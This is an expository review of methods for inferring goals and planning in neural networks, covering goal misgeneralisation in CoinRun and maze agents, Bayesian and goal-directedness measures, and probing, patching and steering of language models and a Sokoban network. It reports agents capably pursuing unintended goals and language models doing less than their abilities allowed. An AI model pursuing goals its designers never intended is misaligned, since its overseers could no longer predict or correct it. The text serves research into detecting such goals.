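# Internal evidence of planning and behavioural evidence of goals in neural networks

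## Explaining a failure from behaviour alone

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well on a measure the designers chose. Nobody specifies how the trained network should reach its results, or can simply read its goals, if it has any, from the weights. When a network fails, its designers can collect behavioural evidence by recording what it does across many situations. They can also inspect the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Since 2024, researchers who do this have found representations of future moves and plans in networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write text. Behavioural evidence has been used for longer and is easier to collect, and it can explain a good deal about simple failures.

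An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Suppose an agent can step up, down, left or right on a grid of squares, and its designers trained it to walk to a green box. In new layouts, which also contain a red box, it repeatedly walks to the red one.

On the malfunction explanation, the agent's steps toward the red box served no goal and came from noise, a habit such as drifting to the right, or a broken mechanism. On the mistaken-pursuit explanation, the agent was pursuing the intended goal, the green box, the whole time, but had wrong beliefs or made a bad choice. It might, for example, confuse red with green in the new layouts. On the other-goal explanation, training left the agent with a goal that its designers never intended, such as reaching red things. The last two explanations are goal-directed because both predict the agent's actions from a goal.

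Such failures are easy to produce. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to teach an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then tested it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where the red line was in the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). They also trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and still ran to the end, dodging enemies competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but applies them to the wrong goal.

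### Why the explanation matters

The explanations predict different behaviour. An agent with a red-box goal will find its way to red boxes in mazes it has never seen, and better navigation will make it fail more reliably. A noisy agent will get stuck. An agent that mixes up colours will behave correctly once it can tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incapable agent can only have accidents.

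*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) quantifies a similar divide by splitting a model's error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the pull toward one particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency in choosing among the options. Failures that are mostly variance resemble industrial accidents, while failures that are mostly bias resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. However, an agent with no goal can also fail in the second way. If it has a fixed habit of drifting right, it makes the same error every time, so its error is nearly all bias. Consistent error rules out noise, but it could still come from a habit or a stable confusion about colours.

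The right repair also depends on the explanation, but a successful repair is weak evidence about the cause. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. Both results suggest that the original training gave the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the right-hand end of the level. They don't settle whether the agent had the wrong goal, because varying the coin's position would replace a wrong goal but would also teach an agent with the intended goal to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar spot.

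### Weighing two explanations

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic for comparing explanations. The prior odds express how much more probable one explanation is than another before anyone looks at the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the one explanation than under the other. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which express how the explanations stand afterwards:

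posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the record of the grid-world agent holds ten steps. If the agent is a random mover, it takes each of the four possible steps with probability 0.25. If it seeks the red box, it steps toward the box with probability 0.85 and takes each of the other three steps with probability 0.05. Seven of the ten steps went toward the box. Each of those seven is 0.85/0.25 = 3.4 times as probable for a seeker as for a random mover, and each of the remaining three is only 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 times as probable. The whole record therefore has a likelihood ratio of

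3.4⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 5,252 × 0.008 ≈ 42

in favour of the seeker. With even prior odds, that makes the seeker about 98% probable. Someone who began by thinking a red-seeking agent a hundred times less likely than a random one ends with odds of 42 to 100, or about 30%. The evidence is the same for both people, and only the starting points differ.

The malfunction family can also include an agent with the habit "keep to the right". It steps right with probability 0.85 and takes each other step with probability 0.05, whatever the grid contains. If the red box stood to the right throughout the ten steps, this habit predicts each step exactly as well as seeking does. The likelihood ratio between seeker and habit is then 1, so the steps no longer favour the seeker.

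The figure of 42 is correct, but it compares the seeker only with a random mover. If we split the malfunction explanation's weight equally between the random mover and the habit, the record is 21.5 times as probable under malfunction as under pure randomness. The seeker's lead over malfunction as a whole is then about 2 to 1. However many more steps we record with the box still on the right, that lead can't exceed 2 to 1.

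Moving the box does help. If it is on the left and seven of ten steps again go toward it, the record favours the seeker over the habit by 17⁴, or roughly 83,500 to 1, even if the other three steps all go right, as the habit predicts. Ten steps for which the two hypotheses make different predictions provide more evidence than thousands of steps that both predict.

In the game CoinRun, a habit can easily be mistaken for a goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, which on its own would suggest some interest in coins, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper plausibly attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

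Langosco and colleagues ran a test to distinguish between two candidate goals in the original experiment, going to the wall at the end of the level and moving right. They made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, but theirs went through it all 114 times it got that far. This rules out going to the wall and leaves moving right, but it doesn't show whether moving right is a goal or a habit. A level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end would be a better test, because only an agent with the goal of getting far to the right would be expected to take the detour.

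### Methods that build on the comparison

The conclusion in the grid example depended on which alternative explanations were considered. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) address this by considering whole families of explanations at once. They define a device as a rule that maps sensory input directly to an action, and an agent as a system described by the goal it optimises. They give the two families equal prior odds, average the likelihood of the observed path over every member of each family, and apply Bayes' rule.

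The test bed was a grid with four coloured balloons and a moving triangle. The devices could react only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. The agents each headed for one of the four balloons, with some allowance for wrong steps. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path under each family, which is lower when the family predicts the path better.

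| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

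The magenta path favours the agents by about 940 to 1. On the blue path, the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed and still came out clearly as an agent. A goal-directed explanation can account for poor play as long as it predicts the path better than reflexes do.

The wall-following path raises the same problem as "keep to the right". Orseau and colleagues point out that the triangle seems less like it "wants to avoid walls" once one allows the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They are surely right about the rule, but their numbers are less decisive than they look, because they included only the four balloon goals in the agent family and never tested wall avoidance as a goal. In another path, the triangle appeared to change its mind and switch balloons halfway. Devices explained this path better than agents that had to keep one goal throughout (64.49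 to 92.14, where lower is better), but agents that could switch goals explained it better still (30.30). The researchers' choice of what an agent could do therefore determined whether the same path was classed as reflex or purposeful behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues turned this comparison into a test for failures. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment while the agent family predicts its path better than the device family. They tried the test in a small grid world, with every accessible square as a possible goal. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that went reliably to the target's old location, and 0.0674 to one that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The test thus clearly separated goal-directed failure from malfunction on a problem small enough to compute. They concede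 that in large environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable and a sensible prior over goals is hard to define.

The test cannot distinguish mistaken pursuit of the intended goal from pursuit of a different one. Langosco and colleagues describe a coin-seeking agent that might fail to recognise the coin in a new place and so navigate competently to the wrong spot. This is effectively mistaken pursuit, but their definition counts it as pursuit of a wrong goal.

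A yes-or-no verdict also loses information about degree. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better than chance they can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises some utility function (a function that assigns a number to each outcome). For every level of success the system could have, they construct the most random behaviour that reaches that level. They then take the one that best predicts the observed behaviour and subtract the accuracy of a uniformly random guess from its accuracy.

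In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, at random. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its moves has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The score is an average log-likelihood ratio against a random mover, the same kind of quantity as the 42 to 1 above, but with the seeker's competence adjusted to fit the data.

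The measure also cannot distinguish pursuing a goal from following a fixed habit that happens to achieve it. A mouse that always turns right scores zero when this gets it the cheese only half the time, but it would score the full 0.69 if the experimenter always put the cheese on the right. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure ignores whether the system maximises or minimises the utility. Easy goals give weak evidence too. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a small grid world, optimal behaviour scored lower for that goal because so many other ways of behaving would also have done well.

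Both approaches assume that pursuing a goal shows up as getting closer to it, and an agent may fall short simply because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take skill out of the measure. They compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

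A score of 1 means that the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose random choice builds a 15 cm tower, a model's measured abilities would allow 18 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm. It scores 0.5, even if a more skilful model could have reached 19 cm.

They estimate those abilities by breaking a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could learn the blocks' heights only through noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit. A separate test asked it only to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then used the errors in that test to calculate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

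Most of the eight language models tested in March and April 2025 did worse than their abilities allowed, especially at gathering information, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on. No model did perfectly on a task that involved planning and then building, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because their results were about as good as their abilities allowed. A model can therefore make a full effort and still get an imperfect result.

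Applied to the grid-world agent, this measure would identify one kind of mistaken pursuit. If a separate test showed that the agent can't tell red from green, we would attribute its poor record to its colour vision rather than to a lack of commitment to the green box. A low score from an agent with good colour vision would be harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues measure directedness only toward the goal stated in the prompt, so a model can score low because it is pursuing another goal. They mention, for example, that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring carefully.

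### What behaviour leaves undecided

When nobody can test the relevant ability on its own, it is hard to tell whether a system lacks a goal or lacks the ability to pursue it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the limiting case of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, which would wander in the same way whether or not it was looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, which reflects the evidence from a chosen set of variables. A system may score near zero because it has no goal, or because those variables don't include what it was pursuing.

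Beliefs add a further difficulty, because an action depends on both a belief and a goal. An observer who knows one can often work out the other, and people usually have a fair idea of an animal's drives. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations fit the same actions. In the grid world, "seeks red things" and "seeks the green box but mistakes red for green" assign the same probability to all ten steps, so observing more steps toward the red box would not distinguish them.

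Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with an imaginary medical system that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. They construct two causal models of the patient that the system might have learned, both of which fit all the observations. The models differ on what happens when patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In one model, treatment 1 then succeeds in four cases out of five and treatment 0 in one out of five. In the other, treatment 0 succeeds in four out of five and treatment 1 in two out of five. An observer therefore can't predict which treatment the system will choose, and if it chooses badly, the choice will look the same as one made by a system with a different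 goal. Their theorems give conditions under which past behaviour is enough to rule out some of the options, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025) tests how well an agent's motives can be inferred from its behaviour. A language model, Llama 3.1-8B, played characters in a grid world, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Classifiers that saw only the behaviour identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, but the best of them identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time, against about 11% for random guessing. An agent that helps another may be kind, expect something in return, or be building an alliance. The high accuracy for motivations probably overstates how well behavioural inference works, since the classifiers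 chose among four options that the researchers had assigned and named in advance, and accuracy dropped when a different model played the characters. Still, as in the grid example, behaviour often shows what an agent is heading for much more clearly than why.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an unprompted case of the same ambiguity. A language-model agent had to walk to a goal square in a grid that also held a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. It might have acquired a preference for keys, it might have believed that it would need the key, or keys may trigger a habit learned from texts in which picking up the key comes next.

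Finally, two agents can act identically but arrive at their actions in different ways. Suppose a planner for the grid world generates possible routes, compares where they lead and takes the first step of the best one. On a ten-by-ten grid, there are 970,200 ways to place the agent, the green box and the red box on different squares. If we ran the planner once on each arrangement and recorded its step in a table, the table alone would then act exactly as the planner did on all of those grids, without generating or comparing any routes. The likelihood ratio between table and planner would be exactly 1, however many of those grids we tested. A larger grid would distinguish this table from the planner, because the table has no entry for it, but for any finite set of tests, some table would pass.

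Nobody expects a network that plays Go to contain a literal table of that kind, because Go has far too many positions, but a network can be something between a table and a planner. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network maps a position straight to a move, and it plays at a high level even without the program's search procedure. By far the simplest way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to win. All the behavioural methods above would attribute that goal both to this network and to a program that looked twenty moves ahead. Telling the two apart requires looking inside them with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activations.

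## What counts as planning inside a network, and how it is detected

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them on. A language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a game-playing network does it for every position on the board. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but nothing in the network labels what they stand for. To find a plan, researchers have to show that some activations carry information about later actions and that the network uses this information to choose its current action. Probes can show that the information is there, but researchers have to alter the activations to show that the network uses it.

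### Reading activations with probes

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations at a chosen place and label each set with the property they hope to find, such as the network's move five steps later. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and test it on new inputs. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum.

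Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four target squares on an 8×8 grid. For each square, the probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which of four directions the next such push would go. Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers per square, so a probe with these five possible outputs that takes one square as input has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

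The probe's small size matters because, if both the puzzle and the player are deterministic, the starting board fixes everything the player will do. A large enough classifier could then learn to work out the moves from the board alone, so it would succeed even on the activations of a network that never looks ahead. A small probe can show that the network has already put the answer into an easily readable form.

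To check this, researchers can train the same probe on the raw input. Bush and colleagues did so and found that the probes on the network's activations did far better. Widening the probes' input from one square to a 7×7 patch helped the raw-input probes much more than the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores the answer for each square at that square.

A raw-board probe that sees one square is a weak baseline, because even an untrained network of this type mixes information from neighbouring squares into the numbers it computes for each square. A fairer baseline is a probe on a randomly initialised network, which has the same architecture but has not been trained. If that probe does just as well, its success comes from the architecture and the input rather than from training. Comparing probes across stages of training also helps show what training contributed. Bush and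 colleagues fitted new probes after every million steps of early training and found that the probes improved as the network learned.

A probe for future words also needs to be tested on ordinary text, because some words are easy to guess. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to predict the rhyme word of a couplet's second line from activations before the model had written that line. The rhyme word came eight tokens later on average. The probes succeeded on couplets, but on ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The success on couplets therefore wasn't due to words at that distance being easy to predict in any text.

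Even a probe that passes every control may be detecting information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) demonstrates this with short stories. Language models were given the first sentence of a story and asked for another that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the coming animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. The rest of the prompt was unchanged, so the model could have used that to produce the original animal. Ma and Rui raise the same possibility for rhymes, where the end of a line may accumulate information about its last word that no later computation uses.

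### Changing activations

Activation patching means replacing some of a network's activations while it runs. Ma and Rui gave models a couplet whose first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and whose second began "and hoped that". They also ran the models on the same text with "fear" in place of "fright" and saved the activations. When they copied one saved activation into the "fright" run, a model finished the line with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". As controls, they inserted zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and these almost never produced a rhyme with "fear". The effect therefore came from the content of the copied activation, not from the disruption of replacing one.

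But the location of the patch matters as much as its effect. In this example they patched the word "fright" itself, in one of the earliest layers, which is nearly the same as editing the prompt. The result shows only that the rhyme depends on the word it has to rhyme with, which was already clear. A patch at the line break that follows is more informative. If it changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to the line break and can read it from there. It may not normally do so, however. Ma and Rui caution that a patched activation may have an influence only because someone has inserted it.

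Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting it to zero, and seeing what goes wrong. If the network can no longer rhyme, the component was probably necessary for rhyming. But the network may also fail because zero is an unusual value that disrupts everything downstream, or it may still rhyme because another component carries the same information. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components guards against the first problem but not the second. Hanna and Ameisen ran this control and found that random ablations only occasionally did harm.

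Steering adds something to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, averaged the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and of many that rhyme with "sick". To turn a "sick" rhyme into a "pain" rhyme, they changed the activations at a single token:

new activation = old activation + 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

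If the next line now rhymes with "pain", adding the direction is enough to cause the rhyme. The natural control is a random direction of the same length. Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban network with the weights of trained probes, and untrained probes scaled to match worked much less often. This control tests whether the steering direction matters. A probe on a random network is still needed to test whether training the network put the information there.

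The strength of the push also matters, because a weak push does nothing and a strong one can drive the activations outside the range in which the network works. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model writing a program began to output only "the" over and over, so the planned word disappeared along with everything else it would have written.

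### Features and feature circuits

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so it can be hard to tell what an ablation has removed. To separate these responses, researchers train an auxiliary network to re-express the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input. Each entry in the list is a feature, which ideally is active for just one recognisable concept. Auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations they receive, while those called transcoders reproduce the output of one of the original network's processing blocks. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features for each layer. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

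A feature circuit is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the language model Qwen-3 14B continues with "an". In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit for this sentence, features for accountants are already active at "is", and they strengthen features that promote "an".

With circuits, researchers don't have to guess in advance which property to probe for, but circuits are still approximations. The arrows are exact only if the model's attention (the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones) is held fixed, and the auxiliary network never reproduces the original perfectly. People also have to name the features. Nainani and colleagues found features that passed their tests for planning even though only one of the ten words each feature promoted most was related to the task. Researchers need ablation and steering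 to check hypotheses drawn from a circuit.

### Definitions of planning

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. On their definition, an agent is planning if it

1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. acts under their influence.

Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning usually required an explicit world model, a component built or trained to predict what each action leads to. Bush and colleagues accept any means of prediction, but they require the planning to happen at the time of the decision, so using a world model during training to learn better reflexes doesn't count. Evaluation is the hardest of the three to observe. Their evidence for it, which they call suggestive, comes from examples in which the decoded plan first takes an obvious but blocked route and then changes to a longer one.

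For a language model, an action is writing a token. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions on a representation of a future token or concept *t* in a model that has read *n* tokens:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* > 1, so *t* isn't simply the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that makes *t* fit.

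Both are necessary for what they call latent planning. Maar and colleagues use the same two names slightly differently. They define forward planning as forming an early representation that encodes properties of a later token, and backward planning as using that representation to produce the words in between. They call planning successful only if the representation affects the later token and the words in between make that token more likely.

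That last requirement is stricter than it looks, because steering could change the words in between without making them lead to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues test for this by taking a line the model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removing both its last word and the line before it. If the model still finishes the line with a word that rhymes with "trick" more often than it would by chance, the remaining words were leading to that rhyme.

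Nainani and colleagues give criteria that a computer can check feature by feature. A feature has *future-token encoding* if a later token is among the top words that the feature promotes. It has *precursor influence* if subtracting it at an earlier position and letting the model write on from there

1. changes the next token,
2. changes at least one token between that one and the future token, and
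3. removes the future token from the output.

The model counts as planning if one feature meets both criteria. It counts as improvising if a feature encodes the future token but affects it only just before the model writes it. The case is classed as "can't say" if the future token already appears in the prompt or the subtraction produces nonsense.

Taken literally, these criteria exclude the simplest kind of planning. In "an accountant", the future token comes straight after the next one, so there is no token in between to change and the second part of precursor influence can't be met. The paper nevertheless presents the criteria as working at any distance. They would also miss a planner whose possible routes all begin with the same corridor, since its next step would be the same whatever it planned afterwards. The criteria are more lenient about the tokens in between, which have to change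 but don't have to lead to the future token.

Ma and Rui distinguish two findings at a given position, meaning a particular layer and token. The position has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other tokens. It is a *causally active planning site* if patching in the activation from a run with another rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme. Most of the models they tested had the representation at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B had an active site there. Neither definition requires the words between the site and the rhyme to change, so an active site is at most evidence of forward planning.

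### Four hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen mention a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose it simply adds two to the last number. When it has just printed 4, a probe could probably predict 8 and 10, but the model needs no plan to produce them. A causal test alone wouldn't reveal the lack of a plan. If we replace the activations for 4 with those for 14, the model prints 16, 18 and 20, so we have changed its distant outputs by changing its present state. The model isn't planning, because it has no representation of 10 that helps to produce the 6 and the 8. Nainani and colleagues' criteria might still wrongly classify this as planning, because a feature for even numbers in general could have 10 among its top words, and subtracting it could disrupt the whole sequence.

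"The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case. A model may well have an Austin representation as soon as it reaches "Texas", and ablating it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning only. The word "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the Austin representation presumably plays no part in producing it. In "an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" depends on the word that follows.

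A sceptic could reply that the model has learned "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen answer that their models also write "is" ahead of "1" in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. That seems a fair answer. But it establishes planning over only one or two words, and it gives no evidence that the model compared alternatives, which Bush and colleagues' definition would also require.

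The lookup table for the grid world contains only the planner's next step for each arrangement of agent and boxes. It has no representation of step five, and a probe that predicted step five would do equally well on the raw input. If each entry instead held the planner's entire route, step five would be stored and readable, but changing it would not change step one, because the table doesn't compute one from the other. A planner that found step five blocked might choose a different step one. The table also doesn't evaluate options when the decision is made, as planning requires, because the planner had already compared them when we filled in the table.

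An agent in a square room might turn right whenever there is a wall in front of it. Its "wall ahead" signal predicts both the present turn and the turn at the next corner. Steering the signal makes the agent turn early, which changes where it stands and therefore all its later turns. This can look like control over a long plan, even though the agent only reacts to the wall in front of it. A test for look-ahead would have to check whether what lies further along the route affects the present move, for instance by opening a door beyond the next corner and seeing whether the agent moves differently now.

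### Ordering the evidence by strength

The definitions disagree about where planning begins, but we can still order the evidence by how much it excludes.

| Finding | Typical test | What could produce it without planning |
|---|---|---|
| A later action can be decoded | A probe beats its controls | A predictable sequence, or information that the network never uses |
| The representation of the later action is causally used | Changing it also changes the steps that lead there | A learned link between two neighbouring steps |
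| Alternatives are evaluated | The network drops a route that leads to a dead end and takes another | A learned rule that recognises common dead ends |
| The end state can be changed and the plan follows | Altering the represented destination produces a new route to it | A reflex that heads straight for whatever is marked as the destination |

Evidence further down the table is stronger, but a network that produces the finding in one row won't necessarily produce those in the rows above. For example, an agent that always steps toward a marked square will follow the mark across an empty room without comparing routes, so it can produce the finding in the last row but not the one above it. The test becomes much more demanding if we put a wall in the way, so that the right first step leads away from the mark. If a network takes this step in many new layouts, and only when we have changed its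 representation of the destination, its behaviour is hard to explain without planning.

### Plans and goals

A plan is the series of steps an agent will take, and its goal is what it chose those steps to achieve. Suppose a probe in the grid-world agent decodes the plan "three steps up, then two to the left", which ends at the red box. We can predict from this plan where the agent will go, but the agent could be aiming for the red box, or aiming for the green box and confusing the colours. Watching it take the steps would leave the same two possibilities open.

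An experiment can change a network's plan without changing its goal. Bush and colleagues steered their network away from a short route and toward a long one, and counted the intervention as a success only if the agent still solved the level by getting the boxes onto the targets. The word "goal" can obscure this distinction in work on language models. Maar and colleagues call the coming rhyme word a goal token, but it is a goal only in the sense of a destination. The model may have selected "night" to rhyme with "light", to finish a sentence about darkness, or both.

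To find a goal, we would need something inside the network that stays the same when the layout changes and the plans change with it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a proposal posted on an online forum, describes what this might look like. It calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. Researchers call a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimiser. The part that holds the goal should be relatively compact, and the process should work in a broad range of environments. This description should also help us predict the agent's internal structure, whereas a behavioural account only has to predict its actions. The definition doesn't include how far ahead the agent looks, because far-sighted and near-sighted agents might differ only in a single number that sets how much later rewards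 count.

The proposal illustrates the gap between behaviour and mechanism with finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. A deterministic automaton always has exactly one possible next state, whereas a nondeterministic one may have several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same inputs but usually needs far more states. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs may therefore find the nondeterministic description much shorter and more useful, even if the machine inside is deterministic. Similarly, a program may get through mazes by searching them systematically or by using good rules of thumb. The proposal raises the question of how much "cached optimization" such rules can hold.

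Its main conjecture is that an agent that behaves as if it had a goal will also have one in this mechanistic sense, provided that the goal is complicated enough and the environments are diverse enough. A commenter objected to the maze example, arguing that the two programs would behave differently in some maze nobody had tried, and that if they never did, the difference inside wouldn't matter. He is right that the internal difference matters only if it can affect behaviour, but that is also a good reason to look inside. We can examine the mechanism today, whereas we may not find a maze where the programs behave differently until someone is already using one of them.

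Failing to find a compact goal in a network is weaker evidence than finding one. Every Sokoban level rewards getting boxes onto targets, so training never requires the network to keep that aim separate from its knowledge of how to push boxes. The preference for boxes on targets could be spread through all the computations that extend and reject routes. Such a network could form, compare and act on plans without having any single part identifiable as its goal.

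## Plans found in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. It can push a box one square at a time by walking into it, but it can't pull one. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck there, and a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor can block the agent from everything further in. One such push can make the level unsolvable, and the agent may make many more moves before it reaches the part it can no longer finish.

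The agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 with every step. Filling the nearest target therefore earns an immediate reward, even when filling it first makes the level impossible to finish. To play well, an agent has to consider what each push will prevent later.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban well. "Model-free" means that it has no explicit world model. The DRC has three layers, each with its own set of numbers for every square of the board. To update a square's numbers, it applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, to that square and its eight neighbours. Information therefore travels one square at a time, except through a coarse summary of the whole board. Before each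 move, the network runs through its three layers three times, in passes called ticks, and carries the results over to the next move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights for two billion steps. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder "medium" set.

### Extra computation and pacing

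Guez and colleagues found that the DRC solves more levels if it has to stand still at the start and process the same board several times. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a 4.7% gain from six of these "thinking steps", with a slight decline beyond sixteen. They also found that, in levels the network solved only with the six steps, the extra time kept it from pushing its first box onto a target about four moves too early.

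The agent also delays without being forced to. At the start of some levels, it walks in a loop without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this pacing as a way to get more time to compute. Most of the 13,702 loops they recorded on medium levels began within the first five moves, and six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early loops. When they replaced a loop with a pause of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These networks replaced many of their loop steps with standing still, and the total time they spent looping and standing still stayed roughly constant.

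These experiments are good evidence that the loops work as pauses. If the loops came from noise, we would not expect a pause to replace them so well. But the experiments don't show what the network computes during a pause. A network with no plan, only a rule against filling a target when another box lies behind it, would still play better after a pause, because information about the distant box would have had time to cross the board. Bush and colleagues raised the same doubt about the DRC's behaviour, which could come from planning or from complex learned rules of thumb.

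Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to decode future box movements from inside the network during the loops. The probe's accuracy improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at matching times outside them. This comparison is less convincing than the behavioural ones because the decoded plans were much worse when a loop began (51% against 68%), so they had more room to improve.

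### Decoding a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues probed a DRC that they had trained themselves. For each square, their probes decoded the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. They chose properties of single squares because the rules of Sokoban are local and the network keeps separate numbers for each square. Most squares are never used again, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". They therefore computed a separate F1 score for each direction. This score combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect probe scores 1.

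For box pushes, single-square probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in all four directions. The same probes on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the probes covered a 3×3 patch, the raw-board scores rose to about 0.4, still far below the network's. The agent's movements were harder to decode, with scores of 0.80 to 0.84 in the final layer.

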